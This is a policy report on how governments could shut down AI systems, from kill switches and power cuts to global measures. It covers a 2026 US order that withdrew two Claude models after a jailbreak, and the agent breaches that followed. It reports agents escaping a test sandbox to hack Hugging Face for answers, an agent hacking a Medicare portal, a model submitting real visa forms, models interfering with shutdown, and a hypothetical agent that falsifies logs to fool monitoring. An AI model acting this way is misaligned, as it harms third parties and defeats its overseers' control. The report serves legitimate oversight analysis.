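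Newsom argues that California has to fill the gap because the federal government leaves regulation to the companies. This justifies giving the state a power to use when the federal government fails to act, but it is a less convincing reason to let California override a federal decision that a shutdown would do more harm than good. Congress could avoid this conflict by letting states issue short, temporary orders that end once a federal official has reviewed the evidence and decided.

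## Whether a shutdown order can be carried out

Even with clear legal authority, officials cannot stop most AI systems themselves. They need a company to withdraw the model, a data-centre operator to switch off machines, or a utility to cut the power. Any of them may be unwilling or unable to act, and each measure also affects customers who have nothing to do with the emergency.

### Six measures, from narrow to broad

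| Measure | Who must act | Time needed | What else stops | Can officials reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a function, such as web access | Developer | Minutes to hours | Legitimate uses of that function | Yes, within minutes |
| Suspend some users | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes, once they know which accounts | Work of innocent customers caught by the same filter | Yes, within minutes |
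| Withdraw a model | Developer and every cloud company that offers the model | Hours | Every product that relies on the model | Yes, within hours, though some customers will have left |
| Stop a developer's computing | Developer and its data-centre operators | Hours to days | All its models and research, including safety work | Mostly, within days |
| Cut power to a data centre | Utility, and whoever controls the backup generators | Hours to days | Services of every other customer in the building | Mostly, but the machines lose whatever was in working memory |
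| Disconnect networks | Internet providers, exchange points and cable operators | Hours for one building; perhaps never complete for a country | Anything from one building's services to a country's payments and phones | Yes, but restoring a national network could take days or weeks |

(The times are rough estimates, and they assume that everyone who must act is willing.)

A developer can restrict a function, suspend users or withdraw a model by changing its own software, which is roughly what American lawmakers mean by a "kill switch". The company would disable or slow technical processes rather than use a physical switch, according to DW. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down by unplugging one machine, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents attacked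 Hugging Face, and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Withdrawing a model can stop an agent quickly, because the agent needs the model to choose each new step. But any passwords it stole and programs it installed would remain, and its victims would still have to find them.

Companies that use agents seem less prepared than those that develop them. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey came from Kiteworks, which sells security software and benefits from such findings. Researchers have seen some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, so a switch has to work even if the model interferes.

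Cutting power to one building is far less drastic than disconnecting a whole country's networks. Unplugging only that building's network cables is milder still, because the machines keep running and investigators can examine them.

### When officials would want to cut the power

People often suggest cutting the power as the last resort against a runaway AI. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law.

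Their own ladder of responses has six rungs, and each can fail:

1. **Detection.** The system may hide its activity, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
2. **Voluntary disconnection.** The developer or cloud provider cuts the system's network access and cancels its passwords, but the system may have accounts that nobody knows about.
3. **Model shutdown.** The developer switches off the model, but copies may be running on machines it does not control.
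4. **Facility shutdown.** The data-centre operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. **Compelled network disconnection.** Officials would have to reach many private companies, and missing one connection could defeat the effort.
6. **Disconnection from the electricity grid.** Backup generators may keep the building running, or the system may have computing power abroad.

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power in a middle-range emergency, where a moderately dangerous system runs on machines they can identify. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

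In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in a data centre that rents space to many companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

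The original developer can't switch the agent off, because its licence gives it no control over the adapted version or the machines. Cancelling the agent's passwords also fails, because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account and nobody has a complete list. That leaves the data-centre operator, the internet companies and the utility.

The example is useful because the agent needs no extraordinary abilities. But the analysis excludes agents that can move to other machines faster than officials can detect them and issue an order. An agent with access to hundreds of organisations would have many places to go, so even this one might leave the building before an order is issued.

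The earlier rungs could also fail together. As an invented example, suppose detection, voluntary disconnection and model shutdown each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail only 0.8% of the time. If an agent could defeat all three by taking over one set of company systems, they would fail together 20% of the time, or 25 times as often. Colgan and colleagues warn that a hostile system would try to cause this kind of joint failure, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

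### Why a power cut might fail

The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and about which institutions would act.

The agent is hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A dangerous system could therefore run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

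Backup power complicates a shutdown order because data centres are built to keep running when they lose grid power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent examples from Virginia. One day in the summer of 2024, 60 data centres near Washington suddenly switched from the grid to their own generators after a standard safety mechanism reacted to a change in voltage, according to C3 News Magazine's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators*. A year later, a fire disabled an electrical substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, as Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

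Some newer data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge is tracking 12 projects that plan to generate most of their own power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Cutting off their gas might not stop them immediately either. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators. Dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of SpaceXAI's Colossus data centre, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

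In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave, to leave more power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). It could ask this because the generators would keep the data centres running. In an AI emergency, cutting off grid power would therefore not be enough, and somebody would also have to stop the generators. The obvious person to do that is the data-centre operator, but an operator willing to stop the generators could switch off the machines directly.

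Suddenly cutting a data centre's power could also harm people who live nearby. Some data centres now use more than a gigawatt, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that grid operators have no assured way to monitor or control such large users. When one abruptly stops drawing power, the grid has too much electricity. The 2024 incident in Virginia involved about 1.5 gigawatts and nearly caused a blackout, according to Gottlieb. In May 2026, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the American grid, issued a high-level warning about data centres. Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, explains that sudden changes in their demand can lead to widespread blackouts. A utility could reduce the danger by preparing the grid first, but this would delay the shutdown.

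A shutdown might cut off service to the government as well as to other customers. In June 2026, the US Defense Department called an xAI data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). Military officials might therefore oppose a shutdown that civilian officials wanted.

### The route through the courts

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity law has no procedure for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what happens inside it. The main federal emergency power over electricity lets the Energy Department order the "temporary" connection of power plants and transmission lines, according to *The President and the Power Grid* in the *Michigan Law Review*. Using this power to disconnect a customer would require reading the law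 much more broadly.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. They consider cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". A court could order the data-centre operator to stop the machines, including any that run on backup power. If the operator knew which machines the agent was using, it could leave other customers' machines on.

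Going through the courts could take too long. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but officials would first have to find the building and gather evidence, and in the white paper's example the firm's own logs would conflict with the officials' account. An agent that copies itself could spread far in the meantime, so the case for using the courts is strongest when the agent stays in one place.

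Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to build and maintain ways of shutting down their models. But the criticism does apply in the example, because the firm that adapted the model would probably earn too little to be covered, and the act gives officials no way to compel the data centre or the utility to intervene.

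### Global options against a rogue AI

If an AI agent had already spread around the world, turning off the computers in one building would achieve little. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed more extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, assuming that the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He drew on existing technical studies and described his analysis as preliminary.

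| Option | How the AI might survive | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics | Shielded buildings, robots and backups | Loss of electricity, communications and computers; possible nuclear war |
| Stopping the system that routes internet traffic | New routes through smaller or private networks | Disruption of finance, traffic control, public safety and industrial equipment |
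| Disabling the internet's address book | Stored copies and numerical addresses | Most websites and online services become unreachable after about a day |
| Disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables | Private links and satellites | Severe disruption, with some regions possibly cut off |
| Releasing specialised AI programs to fight it | Better defences than the programs can overcome | Loss of computing power; the programs might themselves escape control |

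A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, so the voltage in the same antenna inside would be about 50 volts. Large data centres may have similar protection, but power lines are exposed.

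Some players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises proposed using nuclear explosions to disable an AI with an electromagnetic pulse, but Vermeer's analysis suggests that this would be a terrible choice in almost any emergency. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse might also do more damage to the people fighting the AI than to the AI.

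He considers the internet's address book, the domain name system, a more practical target than its routing system. Twelve organisations run the central domain name servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. However, the system mainly spares people from having to remember numerical addresses, and a capable AI could use those addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But this would only slow the AI's spread, and people would then have to organise to remove it without a working internet.

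The AI programs in the table are speculative and could work in two ways. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, which would also take it away from everyone else. The other would find the rogue AI and delete it.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread globally. He adds that if officials could identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. But Colgan and colleagues show that even this milder option could fail in the first hours.

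### Models beyond one government's order

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download them. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over an hour to download on a one-gigabit connection. The developer can't shut down the copies remotely and usually doesn't know who has them.

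A government could order websites to remove a model's files and cloud companies to stop running it. This would have some effect on the use of the largest models, which need expensive chips that few individuals own, but smaller models can run on a laptop.

How much partial compliance helps depends on the danger. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a published model and 95% of them obey an order to delete it. If the model gives harmful medical advice, the order has probably prevented most of the damage. If someone wants to use it to design a pathogen, any one of the 500 remaining copies is enough.

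A shutdown order also has little force abroad, as with the European and British powers, though a government can press domestic companies that run machines elsewhere. If a foreign company runs the model in a foreign data centre, the government may only be able to tell internet providers to block the service. A block would stop most ordinary users but not someone who connected through a third country. It also might not stop an agent abroad from attacking, since the agent could send its traffic through other machines.

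### Testing the phrase "kill switch"

A shutdown order is easiest to carry out when one company serves the model from its own machines, because that company can cut off every user and officials know whom to contact. It is harder to carry out if the company has licensed the model to others, as in the Brown example, or if cloud companies run copies of it.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. For example, a hacker or the AI itself could take over the switch and cut off services that people depend on. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the switch separate from the systems the model can reach and by requiring two people to use it. These precautions would delay a shutdown by a few minutes, which seems acceptable unless the danger is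 growing extremely fast.

The term "shutdown order" is misleading for an open-weight model. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and networks, and that to shut it down officials would "have to find all of it". Officials can make an open-weight model harder to obtain and run, so "recall" would be a better word, though they would be unlikely to get every copy back.

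An AI system used in hospitals may be easy to shut down but dangerous to lose. Suppose a model helps doctors decide which brain scans to read first. The developer could withdraw it in minutes, but without enough staff to sort the scans by hand, the hospital could leave a patient with a stroke waiting too long. The hospital might not know that its scanning software relies on the model, because it bought the software from another company.

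An order could give hospitals a few hours' notice or let them keep a version of the model with no access to outside networks. That would be reasonable if the danger came from an agent attacking other organisations. If the model were giving wrong answers about scans, hospitals should stop using it immediately, even if that causes delays.

Gruetzemacher warns that cutting electricity over a wide area would be far worse for patients because it could affect life-support equipment. He also expects leaders to be more willing to order drastic measures if they know people can cope with the consequences. Officials would therefore find it easier to withdraw the model if hospitals had practised working without it.

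## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within five hours, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until July 1. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused general access to an AI model to be suspended.

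The order is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, so it had good reason to play down the danger. The government had a drastic decision to defend and published little of the evidence behind it. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that almost everything on the public record was second-hand.

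### From the launch to the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block most requests related to hacking. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using those abilities, so a way around them could have serious consequences.

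The US government helped test the safeguards before the launch. The government also approved the release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Another source close to the company says only that the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

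Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Jassy said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

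Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Anthropic's side describes a call at 1 pm Eastern in which officials gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without giving details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute deadline after the written order. By both sides' accounts, officials sought a withdrawal before they issued the order, and Anthropic had not complied by then.

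The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. The programmer Simon Willison had set up a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm (Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence to give either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, so the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

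Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could not cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. Checking the account holder's nationality might not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many companies had built Claude models into their own software, where a foreign employee could use one indirectly.

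This technical problem only partly explains the worldwide withdrawal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after reading the letter to say that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this account is accurate, officials intended the withdrawal and used a law about foreigners' access to achieve something they had already demanded and may have had no other quick way to order.

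That makes the legal objections more serious. The Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this advice was still on the department's website. Part of the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

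### The dispute over the bypass

In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no technical evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official.

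Officials may also have been worried about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), another publication reported that the White House suspected Chinese access to Mythos. That publication did not know what evidence there was, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

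These suspicions could explain why the order covered Mythos. A way around Fable's safeguards is no reason to withdraw Mythos, because trusted organisations were deliberately given that model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique had revealed a few simple flaws and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. When Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, some less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

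The security expert Katie Moussouris read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the examples in the report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the same method might have unlocked more dangerous abilities on other tasks. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, says it did not. The US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the results are not public.

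Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt" new releases of frontier models, since every model has some jailbreaks. That would be true if the government required perfect safeguards, but it eventually accepted one that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An administration official also told Axios that models less capable than Mythos were not considered threats. The government slowed some releases without halting the industry. OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request on June 26 and released it more widely in July.

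### How the order ended

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington within two days. They hoped to show the problem was already solved, but the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wanted further fixes, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic trained a new filter that recognises the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says CAISI's researchers, who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and Fable passes these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

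On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained under the original order until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew all the controls. He cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that one condition was that Anthropic would actively look for security risks and deal with them.

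Anthropic described its commitments to the government as follows:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

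Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. The draft has four criteria: how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale would have been useful on June 12, when the company and the government disagreed about whether the problem was serious.

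The broader rules for access before release come from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter. It called for a voluntary system in which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early use. Federal agencies had until August to set it up. The system is voluntary mainly in name. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this route, according to S&P Global (2026).

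### Effects on customers, allies and rivals

Nobody has published a measurement of the harm the order caused. The Next Web (2026) reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23. Legion, whose software developers work in Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026). A company asking a judge to suspend an order has to claim irreparable harm, so its description is not neutral. Fable had been public for only three days when the order came, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Few businesses can have depended on Fable, although some had probably begun to build products with it.

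As reported in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus lists the order among the government actions that could damage its business but gives no figure for the loss. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. This was slow growth for Anthropic, but he offers several explanations other than the order, including stronger competition. The order also came in the previous quarter.

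The same figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion in an average 18 days. That is a rough upper limit on the sales Anthropic lost during the order, and the actual loss was probably far smaller because only two models were offline. This does not include customers' losses or business that Anthropic lost later.

Customers also faced false reports. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew an article that said Fable had returned on June 19 and advised developers on how to use it. Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22. Tech Jacks Solutions also corrected a second article, which had reported a return with identity checks. There is no record of how many people acted on either report.

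The effect on allies was mostly political. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain", and that this showed why Britain needed its own AI (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). A minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of the few organisations to test both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain still did not get an exemption, and the White House reportedly said there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

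Chandler (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that the European Union also asked for an exemption. Politicians in France, Germany and Finland called for less dependence on American technology. Nolan (2026) notes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that on June 3, before the order, the European Commission had proposed a large programme for this purpose. The order strengthened an existing policy, and it is too early to say whether any government spent more because of the order.

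Five Democratic senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models, which are cheap and which Washington cannot switch off. The only figure they gave for the order's effect was that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled afterwards (Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026)). Investors may have expected the company to gain customers, but a share price can rise for many reasons, and the increase doesn't show that anyone switched.

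### Evidence, breadth, alternatives, duration and review

The government acted within about a day of Jassy's call. It had Amazon's report, warnings from other companies and whatever its own tests had shown by then. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said his bureau relied on CAISI for such assessments. Neither he nor the official who spoke to Axios said how much of the testing took place before the letter went out, and only those earlier tests could have justified issuing it.

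The order was broader than the reported problem. It withdrew Fable from people who used it to write essays or analyse data, and Mythos from American companies that used it to repair their software. The government let some of those companies use Mythos again after two weeks. If the government's concern was the list of foreign users, it could have left Mythos with trusted American organisations from the start.

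Officials had fewer good alternatives for Fable. They could have told Anthropic to send every computer security request to an older model until the tests were complete, and other users would hardly have noticed. But this would have relied on the same kind of filter that Amazon had just got past. They could also have set a deadline of a few days for a repair. Officials say they tried persuasion first and Anthropic refused, while Anthropic's side says it heard of no security threat before the 90-minute demand.

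The controls lasted 18 days, compared with 20 months for the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. But the letter imposed them "until further notice", so nobody could know in advance how long they would last. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but six days later four House members still had to ask what would get the order lifted (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, later sponsored the kill-switch and FRONTIER bills.

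The order's worst feature was its lack of review. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed it, and said that this kind of letter did not require formal review. The only outside check was a lawsuit, and the government withdrew the order a week after Legion filed its complaint. In August, the senators were still asking what notice a company would get, how it could present technical evidence and where it could appeal.

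### Proportionate or excessive?

The best argument that the order was proportionate starts with Anthropic's own description of Mythos. If the company was right about the model's hacking abilities, a serious flaw in Fable's safeguards could have given criminals and foreign spies access to them. Several companies had warned of the danger, and Anthropic had declined to pause voluntarily. Officials could restore access at any time, but attackers could have done immediate and lasting damage. Older models remained available throughout. On this view, a suspension of a few weeks caused little disruption and allowed time for tests and a better filter, which made it worthwhile even if the danger proved to be small.

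The main argument that the order was an overreaction is based on the finding that other public models could do everything in the Amazon report. If so, the order took a useful tool from the public and network defenders, while attackers could use other models. It also made allies doubt American suppliers and made companies afraid of unexplained government letters. The government had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models, which makes it harder to trust a decision based on secret evidence. There is no direct evidence that the dispute caused the order.

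The missing fact is how much the bypass would have added to what attackers could already do with other models. In the decision rule described earlier, this determines the share of the loss that the order could prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the order cost $2 billion in all and that attackers using Fable might have done $100 billion of damage. If the order would have prevented half of that damage, it was worthwhile if the probability of an attack was above 4%. If attackers could have done 99% of the damage with other models, the order would have saved at most $1 billion, and it would have been an overreaction even if an attack was certain.

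Anthropic's comparison suggests that the bypass added very little, but the comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. The government could settle much of the dispute, without revealing how the bypass worked, by publishing how Fable with the bypass compared with other models on a wider range of hacking tasks and when officials had those results.

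## Government action after the AI agent breaches of 2026

A month after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. This time the intrusion was real, and the White House at first responded by monitoring the situation.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off. On July 8, 2026, they began using a flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

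OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents crashed the internal service on July 4, OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, a day before the agents got out again.

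Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered the link between its agents and the attack on July 20, told Hugging Face, and informed the public on July 21.

OpenAI then stopped much of its own work, according to its technical report. It halted ExploitGym on July 20 and had shut down almost all work with the main model's family by July 23. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI presents all of these steps as its own decisions.

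The US government did much less. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed by July 23 and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that week, and on July 31 House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing.

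Representative Greg Casar led a separate request for information in August. According to a follow-up letter from his office, OpenAI replied by pointing to its published reports and to a review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked those organisations to examine only July 7 to July 13. The outside review therefore did not cover the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

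### When governments found out

| Incident | When it happened | When the affected government learned of it | First official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 23 | The White House monitored the situation |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | September 10 | The agency took the portal offline on September 15 |
| False applications on the US visa website | May and August | By October 9 | A White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of such incidents |
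| False homicide tip to Philadelphia police | July | Early October | The police criticised the delay |

The portal holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked the portal after failing to get some of the information it was looking for. It read internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

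Emails and text messages released by the Australian government in November show that officials were slow to learn of the breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the message about 36 hours later and began checking it after the weekend. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until September 19.

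The portal stayed online for 89 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done and did not tell Australia for at least another 29. The agency took the portal offline five days later. A reporting deadline could have eliminated most of the 29-day delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 55 days before it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He said it had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A hasty report can be wrong, but someone else could have exploited the same flaw while OpenAI checked the facts. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's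 email.

By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government set up a taskforce to review its procedures and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The government is also considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans an AI safety law in 2027.

Australian officials were also reluctant to tell the public. On September 18, the agency's head of security said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. The portal had already been offline for three days, which weakened the case for secrecy to protect it until it was repaired. The next day, a ministerial adviser suggested telling the AI Safety Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised", which sounds more like avoiding blame than seeking technical help.

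The incident on the US State Department's website did even less damage. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, once in May and 19 times in August. The model did not compromise the department's systems, and the department processed none of the applications. But the August submissions came after the Hugging Face breach, from which every developer could have learned that agents could leave a test.

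### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord on AI safety. It calls for internal checks, risk assessments and outside reviews of what the companies' models can do. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

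An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

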